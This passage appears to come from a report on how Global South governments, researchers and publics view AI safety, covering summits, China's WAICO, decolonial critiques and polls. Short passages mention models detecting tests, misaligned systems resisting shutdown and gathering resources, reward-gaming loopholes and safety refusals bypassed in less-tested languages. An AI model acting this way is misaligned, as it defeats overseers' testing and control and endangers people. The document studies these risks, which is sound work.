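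Governments did not write the brief, so it is not evidence of what they think. That week, the European Union and 20 countries, including Germany, responded to the same concern with a joint statement calling for international cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to CCTV.

### India, Brazil and the African Union

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and the subject had changed along with the name. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, The National (2026) reported. Its main message was that all of humanity should share equitably in the benefits of AI. Its seven pillars include "democratising AI resources" and "secure and trusted AI", which is much milder language than Bletchley's warning of "catastrophic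 harm". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the summit for "less hype, less fear", but he also wanted the new scientific panel to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). India is also funding its own AI, including data in more than 22 Indian languages.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has often attacked large technology companies' hold over AI. His government plans to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) on AI over four years, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. In July 2025 Lula hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. They adopted a separate statement on AI that rejected competing systems of governance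 and called for the United Nations to be at the centre. Their summit declaration asked for governance that meets the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South, and reduces "potential risks", a phrase that could cover anything from biased hiring software to human extinction.

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024 with five areas of work: using AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, attracting investment and cooperating. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, issued a declaration that aims to make the continent a leader in "ethical, trustworthy, and inclusive" AI. They also proposed a $60 billion fund for computing power, skills and companies. Both documents treat safety mostly as something that makes AI worth adopting. Researchers at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance sorted the countries of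 the Global South into four types and classed most African Union members as "development-first". Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, kept to this priority in July 2026, when he helped launch a commission of heads of state and technology executives whose main concern is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

Yao Xu and colleagues complain that the New Delhi summit moved away from safety towards development, innovation and investment. They make the same complaint about the 2025 Paris summit and the renaming of the British and American safety institutes. So rich countries had begun to play down safety before India's summit. At the Geneva dialogue, the American delegate talked about adoption and economic growth.

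### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an international body centred on developing countries' demand for access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua reported that on 9 November China's foreign ministry put the number of founding members at 38 and said China was the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation was still being set up, and the ministry promised it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

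Under the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and each member has one vote in its council. Members decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, as Anna Sytnik explained in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* in September. This formal equality matters to small states, which have no vote in the companies and laboratories that shape AI. But members can vote only on what WAICO does, and China has most of the models, chips and money in the group.

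China is offering 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia, the Arab states, Africa and Latin America, and wider access to Mazu, its AI system for early warnings of dangerous weather. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists these offers and the first members. Brazil, Russia and Malaysia were the only members besides China in the top 30 of an index of national AI strength, so most members stand to gain more expertise from WAICO than they can contribute. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, instead hopes to use membership to promote Russian AI abroad.

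Experts at a meeting of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and said it had no Western and few African participants. Tanner and colleagues, who summarised the meeting, also note the view that China builds capacity abroad more through open models than through diplomacy. The remark about Africa is wrong, or at least ungenerous. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, including South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The doubt about WAICO's commitments is fairer, since 5,000 training places over five years come to about 26 a year for each of the 38 members.

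WAICO is unlikely to do much about loss of control soon. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aim as "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, but the passage on WAICO in WAIC's chair's statement is almost entirely about helping poorer countries catch up. Elsewhere, the statement calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and for global emergency procedures against criminal and terrorist uses of AI. WAICO could one day run such procedures, but it covers only civilian AI, so it could not deal with autonomous weapons or AI in the command of nuclear forces.

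### Who hesitates to join

The main reason for hesitation is the United States, which leads its own group, Pax Silica. The partnership was launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare earths, and had 24 members by July 2026. India belongs to it and did not sign the WAICO agreement, though Brazil, Russia and several other BRICS members did. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article in The Week, gives security concerns and India's alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India may end up isolated when others write the rules.

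Yuniar (2026), in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*, reports that when Indonesia joined the China-led WAICO, analysts quickly warned that it could lose access to American models and technology. Indonesia's economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, replied that WAICO is "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls Brazil's membership a hedge between the United States and China. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica.

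Such hedging may become harder. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, though this is unconfirmed. If Washington sends it, governments will have to choose for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they think AI is.

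Singapore has been invited to join WAICO but had not decided by September whether to do so. In a parliamentary answer, the country's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), said that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica. The minister thought it "less meaningful" to compare such initiatives one by one than to look at Singapore's relations with each partner as a whole.

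### Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states

Singapore, Japan and South Korea are rich and technically advanced, so they do not fit the usual pattern of poor countries asking for access to AI. Singapore has made itself a place where Chinese and American scientists can work together on AI safety. In April 2025 its government brought researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. They produced the first Singapore Consensus, which divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

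A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen sat on the steering committee with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Most of these men also take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but the Singapore meeting attracted more people from industry. Contributors came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

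The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention often fails. It also treats loss of control as a present problem for testers, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Companies increasingly use AI to check other AI, so their staff may not be able to confirm that the checks work. The contributors therefore want tests that work even when a model detects them, and ways to verify oversight done by AI.

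The Consensus sets research priorities but is not binding, and its contributors spoke for themselves. But Singapore's government chose the subject and paid officials to help run the meeting, which shows more interest in loss of control than signing a declaration. Singapore also has a commercial reason to support this research. According to Casper and Mindermann, doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents now hold back their adoption. Singapore wants businesses to use agents, so it can promote both safety and growth with the same research.

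Japan and South Korea both have government AI safety institutes, and staff from each contributed to the Consensus. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit where companies made their Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and its UN ambassador will help chair the global dialogue in 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, while it chaired the G7, the group of leading rich democracies. The process led to a voluntary system in which companies report how they manage risks. Ministers updated it in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it at their summit the next month. Both countries belong to Pax Silica, and their positions are much closer to Europe's than to those of most WAICO members.

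The Gulf states have money and energy, which most of the Global South lacks. MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, helped finance OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. An investor can ask a laboratory hard questions about safety before investing, but afterwards profits only if the laboratory keeps selling. The Fudan researchers group the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with India and Brazil, as states that want control over their own technology and rules. The Emirates and Qatar have joined Pax Silica, while Oman was the only Gulf monarchy among the first signatories of WAICO. A researcher at G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which is a small sign of interest in safety research but little evidence of official policy.

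### Does putting access first mean discounting catastrophe?

One could argue that the UN consultation shows that most governments dismiss the fears of Bengio and Yao. On this view, a government that believed AI might cause a catastrophe would not ask for data centres before safeguards, just as nobody would ask for a factory in their town if they expected it to explode.

Governments rank demands partly by what they can achieve. Kenya can train engineers and ask others to help pay for the training, but it cannot stop a training run in California. A Kenyan official who thought catastrophe quite likely could still sensibly rank capacity building first at a UN meeting. At a discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe asked what middle powers and poorer countries can do about AI safety when they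 do not control where frontier AI comes from.

A country's safety also depends on its government's technical capacity. Australia is rich and has good cybersecurity agencies, but it did not hear from OpenAI about the June intrusion into a government website until September. A government without such agencies would find it even harder to detect an intrusion or to judge whether a company's account of it was true.

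Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from AI (Organiser, *India, 27 other nations and EU sign first international declaration*, 2023). According to the UK government, which chaired the meeting, participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

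| Country | Signed at Bletchley, 2023 | Signed WAICO agreement, 16 July 2026 | In Pax Silica, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nigeria | Yes | No | No |
| Rwanda | Yes | No | No |
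| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | No |

Of the governments that signed the warning, some now side with the United States, some with China, and some with neither. A "No" in the first column means little, because Britain invited only some countries to Bletchley.

This evidence shows that governments can ask for access without discounting the risk of catastrophe, but not that these governments worry about catastrophe very much. The British wrote most of the Bletchley text, and signing it committed other governments to nothing. When governments of the Global South have had more influence over the wording, as in New Delhi and at the BRICS summit, the texts have used "secure and trusted" and "potential risks" instead of "catastrophic".

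The two demands can also conflict. Guterres told WAIC in July that his first priority was capacity and his second was safety. He praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success" because countries can adapt open models, and then asked for common standards for testing and risk assessment. Such standards are hard to enforce once anyone can modify a model, and Guterres did not explain how to do it. He did tell the General Assembly in September that uncontrolled AI was an existential threat, alongside the climate crisis, according to CCTV.

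A government could reduce the conflict by asking for weather warnings, medical software and local-language models, which bring much of the benefit of AI without the most dangerous abilities. It could also ask for help with testing, which makes a country both safer and more capable. The conflict is hardest to reduce with general-purpose frontier models, because a model that can help a hospital write software can also help a criminal attack the hospital.

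### The fear of new dependence

Officials from the Global South who describe AI as a threat to their countries' future often mean dependence on foreign technology. Academic critics call a similar fear AI colonialism. In a July 2026 United Nations statement, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned that AI could leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". Yao Xu and colleagues expect developing countries to keep supplying data, buying products and obeying other people's rules unless there is effective cooperation.

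Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the campaign group AI Safety Connect, heard this fear from delegates at a meeting in October. He said in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) that some African countries are still building power grids and internet connections but already feel pressure to join an AI race that they have neither the money nor the preparation for. He thinks it is dangerous for them to skip stages of development to catch up. He wants to slow the race, not stop it, so that countries have time to decide who benefits. This would need an agreement between China and the United States. Miailhe also wants a slowdown for safety reasons, so he may have been quick to hear support for one in the delegates' remarks. Most of the governments discussed here have asked for help to speed up.

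Recent events give these governments reason to worry about relying on American technology. The US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members now want assurances of continued access to American frontier models. Even close partners can lose services that their hospitals or banks rely on, through decisions they had no part in.

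Chinese technology reduces that dependence but may make countries dependent on China. Yao Xu and colleagues praise Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia with a complete "sovereign" AI system. The system runs on Chinese chips and uses open models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. Malaysia can keep the weights it has already downloaded, which is an advantage over renting an American model. But it will still need Chinese suppliers for new chips, and for new models if the old ones fall behind. Beijing has proposed export controls, so it too may restrict what it supplies.

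## Researchers from the Global South on colonialism and catastrophe

Some scholars call the AI industry a continuation of colonialism, going further than the officials who worry about depending on foreign AI. They care most about data, minerals and underpaid workers, and several think talk of human extinction draws attention away from these. Other researchers from Africa, India and Latin America fear mass death or extinction. They argue that poor countries would suffer most in a catastrophe and have the least say in preventing one. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, and some of their leading members have written together since 2025.

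### AI as a form of colonialism

Colonial governments seized land, used up resources, exploited workers and decided how people should live. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use "coloniality", a term from Latin American social theory, for the parts of this pattern that survive today. In their terms, a "metropole" holds power and makes the rules, and a "periphery" has to live with them. London was once a metropole for Nairobi, and the three researchers think a technology company can be one now.

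AI companies need people to label the text and images that models learn from. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many of these "ghost workers" live in former colonies, where they earn very little and labour laws are weak. The researchers admit that the work also brings income and flexible hours.

The companies also need data. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Birhane (2020) objects to the phrase "data mining" because it treats people as raw material that anyone may take. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and presented this as humanitarian help. Birhane argues that Facebook had given itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about Africans. Lenders on the continent judge borrowers by their browsing history, "likes" and location. Mohamed and colleagues add that some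 companies use poorer countries as testing grounds. The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain.

The South African scholar Adams (2024) also discusses AI's physical materials in *The New Empire of AI*, in a chapter with a section called "The Battle for the Heart of Darkness", after Joseph Conrad's novel about the Congo. The University of Cape Town's *The Global Empire of AI* (2025), an account of the book's launch, reports that AI depends on rare minerals, undersea cables, and data centres that use a lot of energy and water. It suggests that people who imagine AI as a "cloud" easily forget that somebody owns these things and can be held accountable for them.

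Most of the profit goes to the companies that own the models, and poorer countries buy the finished product. Birhane cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of its software, which leaves local programmers to write add-ons for foreign packages. Imported technology may also suit local conditions poorly. Mammograms save lives in rich countries, but in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger and treatment is scarce, examination by hand serves women better. Birhane fears that hospitals will also adopt imported AI that doesn't suit their patients.

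Birhane does not want Africans to reject AI, and praises a Kenyan researcher's program that detects disease in cassava plants. She distinguishes the older colonialism, which governments led and soldiers enforced, from the new kind, led by companies that win people over with products. The comparison is weakest here, because Kenyans can delete an app but could not refuse colonial rule. Still, a borrower who needs a loan or a ministry that needs software may have little choice.

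The comparison also fits China awkwardly. Mohamed and colleagues warn that simple contrasts between "the West and the rest" can mislead. They also quote Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, who predicted in 2017 that developing countries would become economic dependents of whichever country supplied most of their AI software, China or the United States. If he was right, China, once a victim of colonial powers, could come to hold a similar position over other countries.

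### What data workers in Kenya earned

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi, to have workers read and label descriptions of child abuse, murder, torture and suicide. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Its contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

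Sama disputed this. It said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 OpenAI paid also had to cover managers, quality checks and the office. Sama's highest figure is still less than a third of what OpenAI paid.

The workers have since organised. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* describes how conditions at Sama led to the formation of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reported in March 2026 that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work behind AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and that a second group, the Data Labelers Association, was fighting for them. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions.

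A defender of outsourcing would compare this pay with other jobs in Nairobi, not with salaries in San Francisco. Clothing companies have moved work to cheap countries for decades, and few people need a theory of colonialism to explain it. Mohamed and colleagues would answer that low wages and weak labour laws are partly a colonial inheritance, and that companies profit from it even if they did nothing to create it. That is plausible. The pay figures alone cannot prove it, but they do show that one of ChatGPT's early safeguards depended on people who earned very little for distressing work.

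### Does talk of extinction hide these harms?

Singh and Vale make the accusation most directly in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*. They assume that a danger depends on how vulnerable and exposed people are, as well as on the threat itself, so an event that a rich country survives easily may destroy a poor one. They argue that AI already threatens the survival of people in the Global South through autonomous weapons, such as those a United Nations panel reported in Libya, the loss of call-centre jobs in countries such as the Philippines, and mining and electronic waste.

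In their view, stories about superintelligence hide this in two ways. Money and researchers are limited, and people in rich countries decide which problems to study. The stories also describe AI as developing beyond human control, so readers forget that companies choose to build it for profit. "Far-off AI apocalypses", they write, "distract from the real military, economic and environmental hazards".

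Singh and Vale's second point is a good one, because OpenAI and Anthropic do have some control over their own research. But their claim that present harms are as large as the extinction others fear is hard to accept. A drone strike or a closed call centre can ruin many lives, but human extinction would kill everyone, including everyone in the Global South. Calling the risk "far-off" has also become harder to defend since the July break-in at Hugging Face.

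Mohamed and colleagues, two of whom worked at DeepMind, are milder. They criticise the Asilomar principles, a 2017 list of guidelines for AI, for concentrating on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI, but they call both "critical issues". They object that the guidelines overlooked whose values the rules would represent and who would suffer first, namely people in conflict zones in developing countries.

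*Attention on Existential Risk from AI*, a post on a forum popular with people who worry about extinction, points out that whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns is a question of fact. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that it does not among the public, but they do not show how foundations and governments divide their money, which is Singh and Vale's main concern.

### Researchers who work on catastrophe

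The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers to work on the risks of very capable AI. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invites projects on preventing large biological attacks and on how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk. The second topic implies that ILINA does not think those governments are concerned enough.

Cecil Abungu, who coordinates the programme, set out its reasoning with four colleagues. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, describe six dangers and connect each to a weakness that many poorer countries share:

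- Economies that sell cheap labour could lose their main advantage if machines do the work.
- Countries with frequent wars could see deadlier ones.
- Rulers whom courts and civil society barely restrain could use AI to watch and silence opponents.
- People who trust technology more, and have had less schooling, could be easier to manipulate.
- Models that learn mostly from Western text could push local cultures further aside.
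- Misaligned systems could resist shutdown, gather resources and kill very many people, possibly everyone.

The last danger, a misaligned superintelligence, is different because good schools and courts would do little to protect a country from it. Abungu and colleagues give a moral reason to include it, calling mass death in poor countries "particularly unjust" if it is caused by technology that rich countries built and mostly profit from. They also argue that extinction would violate the duty to future generations that many communities in the Global South recognise, so the fear of it is not only Western.

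They doubt that poorer countries can protect themselves through domestic law. If a government blocked a dangerous foreign model, people could still reach it through a VPN, and the data centres running it would probably be abroad. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated how its society uses AI. This was too sweeping, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, though Brazil is much richer and has better-staffed regulators than most of the countries they have in mind. They want governments to form coalitions and put pressure on AI companies and Western states while the most capable systems are still in development.

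### Clinics, power cuts and safety tests

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers and Western institutes test models in rich countries and tend to assume that the results hold elsewhere. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million project to bring AI to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives for every 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization's threshold for universal care is 4.45.

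A safety test may assume that a nurse will notice a bad recommendation and overrule it. In a crowded clinic the nurse may have no time, and a power cut or a lost connection may disable alarms. Ireri and colleagues therefore want systems that fail safely even when nobody is monitoring them. They cite the campaign to eradicate malaria between 1955 and the late 1960s, which worked in many regions but failed in tropical Africa, largely because its planners relied on experience from elsewhere.

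They also object to how companies define a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's yearly output, but 150% of Kenya's and twenty times its foreign reserves. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the same cyberattack would probably do much less damage in Kenya's smaller economy, but this strengthens their case for a different measure. They propose counting any loss of 5% of a country's output as a catastrophe, which for Kenya would be about $6.5 billion, far below the companies' financial thresholds.

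They are careful not to claim too much about misalignment. A model trained to raise a score will exploit loopholes in Lagos as readily as in London, because the mathematics is the same, but the chance of exposing the fault differs. A model may refuse to help with a poison when someone asks in English and comply in a language its developers hardly tested. Tests in African languages could therefore find faults that endanger everybody, which gives foreign developers a self-interested reason to pay for them.

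Outside Africa, this work is more scattered. Encode Justice (2025), a youth campaign group, asked in a report for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons and, within six months, a feasibility study on AI safety institutes in the Global South. Podar (2025), in *[Report] Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* says the report's contributors came from eight countries in the Global South. In India, Balaraman Ravindran heads a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and has sat on the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report*.

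In Latin America, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, has studied AI along with other global catastrophic risks. At a Brookings (2025) panel in February on AI safety and the "global majority", the Argentine researcher Maia Levy Daniel represented the region and Grace Chege of ILINA represented Africa. A July report from the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) recommends informal diplomacy to prevent catastrophic risks, especially in Latin America, so that companies and civil society can take part before governments agree on formal rules.

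### Where the two groups disagree

They disagree first about slow harm. Ireri and colleagues count a risk as severe only if the damage comes suddenly and would not have happened without frontier AI. A thousand deaths over ten years would not qualify, and neither would low wages or a dying language. They exclude such harm because it needs different remedies, not because they think it unimportant. But Singh and Vale think harm that builds up slowly is what people overlook. Yet both papers' definitions rest on the same idea, that vulnerability and exposure turn a hazard into a disaster.

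The critics of colonialism also tend to attribute the danger to the pursuit of profit, much as Chinese Marxists such as Yuan Wei do. If they are right, society can deal with the danger by changing who owns AI and what it is for. Abungu and colleagues think the danger would remain even then, because nobody yet knows how to give a machine reliable goals.

According to its publisher, Adams's book concludes that AI can help everyone only if rich countries stop dominating its production. In practice, this conflicts with the concerns of people who fear catastrophe, who will worry that more producers means more chances of a fatal mistake. As with governments' requests for access, the conflict is much sharper for frontier models than for a program that helps cassava farmers.

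Both groups believe that a few foreign companies have great power over people who cannot hold them to account. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, reports that the United States, Western Europe and China had produced 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models. The Mozilla Foundation's *Proposed Undersea Cables in Africa Exemplify Digital Colonialism* says that Meta and Alphabet's cable projects let them own infrastructure that carries up to 95% of Africa's internet traffic. Birhane considers such power an injury in itself, while ILINA is also concerned that it leaves Africans unable to stop dangerous experiments in foreign laboratories.

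Both also have ties to the countries they criticise. The British and Canadian governments helped pay for one contributor's work on Ireri's paper, and Adams has advised the Gates Foundation. These ties do not discredit either argument, but if one side is accused of speaking for foreign donors, it can easily point to the other's ties.

### Working together since 2025

ILINA's researchers answer the charge of distraction partly by accepting much of their critics' argument. Abungu and colleagues cite decolonial studies and list the loss of local culture as one of six dangers. But they insist that "getting serious about AI generally is not enough", because more capable systems will bring dangers that rules for today's systems do not cover.

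Adams and Abungu then joined 23 other researchers in writing *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), which includes existential risk in its definition of AI safety and lists "data-colonial dependency" among Africa's main risks. The researchers found that only 26.8% of the states measured had done anything concrete about AI's safety, accuracy or reliability, and that Africa had no AI safety institute. They call for an institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum.

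Some of the agreement is only in wording. Under a heading that includes "loss of control", Segun and colleagues write about military drones, mercenaries and terrorists who use AI for propaganda. Unlike Abungu and colleagues, they do not discuss machines that resist their operators. Their paper therefore adds catastrophe to an agenda that is still mostly about present harm.

Since then the institutions have moved closer together. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is now one of the projects of Adams's Global Center on AI Governance, and several contributors to Ireri's paper belong to the hub. The centre also helped launch a Global South network on trustworthy AI. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* lists Ravindran and Urvashi Aneja, who founded India's Digital Futures Lab, among the speakers.

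After the Geneva dialogue in July, Orembo (2026) repeated the old complaint in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, writing that international efforts increasingly measure one category of risk and overlook others. She sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, so her view may matter more in Nairobi than most academic papers do. Ireri and colleagues could reply that their tests would cover African clinics and power grids, which would meet part of her objection, though the tests would not raise anyone's pay.

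## What surveys show about attitudes to AI across countries

The officials, scientists and scholars who argue about AI may not share the views of most people in their countries. Pollsters usually ask the public whether AI does more good than harm, whether they trust it and those who run it, or whether they fear it will cause a catastrophe. A person can find a chatbot useful, distrust the company behind it and worry about superintelligence, but newspapers often treat answers to all three questions as one measure of optimism. Pollsters have asked people in China the first two questions several times, but have hardly ever asked them about catastrophe.

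### Benefits and harms

Two American pollsters, Gallup and the Pew Research Center, each published a survey of 37 countries in September 2026. Gallup found that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of its countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found that people were pessimistic about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These findings can both be true, since someone may enjoy using AI and still expect it to put others out of work. In both surveys, worry was greatest in richer countries. Gallup's own account mentions high levels of worry in the West (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

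The most quoted figures on China come from the polling company Ipsos, which asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed, the highest share of any country polled, compared with 35% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that by 2025 agreement had risen by 9 percentage points in China, 5 in Britain and 12 in Germany, and was still below 45% in the United States.

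"Products and services" probably makes people think of translation apps rather than superintelligence. People who agree can also be anxious. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in 2025 an average of 52% across 30 countries were excited about such products and 53% said AI made them nervous, so some people must have been both.

Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, give the answers of 5,023 Americans and 28,333 adults in 24 other countries, not including China. These are the results for some of the countries:

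| Country | More concerned | More excited | Has heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 13% | 41% |
| Kenya | 31% | 17% | 12% |
| South Africa | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 21% |

Indians were much less worried than Americans but hardly more excited, and about a quarter of them gave no answer. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited. American opinion has barely changed since then. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

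### Trust in AI and in the people who run it

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest survey of trust. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 83% expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 70% thought regulation was needed. According to *China's Last Bus*, an essay in Asterisk magazine on Chinese enthusiasm for AI, the study found that 73% of respondents in China were willing to rely on AI's output and share information with it at work, compared with 52% of Americans.

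In October 2025, the public relations firm Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By this measure, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, as did 67% of Brazilians, 36% of Britons and 32% of Americans. Fewer than 100 Chinese respondents distrusted AI, too few for Edelman to analyse separately.

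Edelman also asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. In China, 83% trusted chief executives, compared with 54% in Brazil, 32% in Britain and 27% in the United States. Everywhere, more people trusted scientists and AI researchers than chief executives (87% in China and 53% in the United States). Jones (2026), in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally*, reports that China was one of the few countries where trust in technology companies rose over the past year.

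Edelman asked people how comfortable they were with the use of AI by government, business, the media and their own employer. In China, 66% to 77% were comfortable, depending on who was using it, compared with 17% to 46% in the United States. Edelman also asked whether people trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI, but not in China. In the other four countries, between 24% and 38% did.

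Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, so Indian respondents were probably judging their government more than its AI policy. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% the United States and 27% China, though young adults tended to trust China more than older adults did. In Indonesia and South Africa, more people trusted China than trusted the United States.

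### Fear of catastrophe

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson report that loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse, and that many people described AI "taking control". Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most negative. The published summary does not compare countries on loss of control, so Nigerians may share that fear despite their general optimism about AI.

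The best evidence on Chinese attitudes to extinction risk from AI is a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked them how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". 17% were worried and 64% were not. Asked to rank possible causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans gave a similar ranking in an earlier poll by the research group Rethink Priorities.

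However, when the students chose the most concerning risk from a list of AI risks, they picked existential risk second most often, after surveillance. They were also more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives. About 31% of the students were worried and 49% worried little or not at all, compared with 72% of Americans who worried little or not at all in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey.

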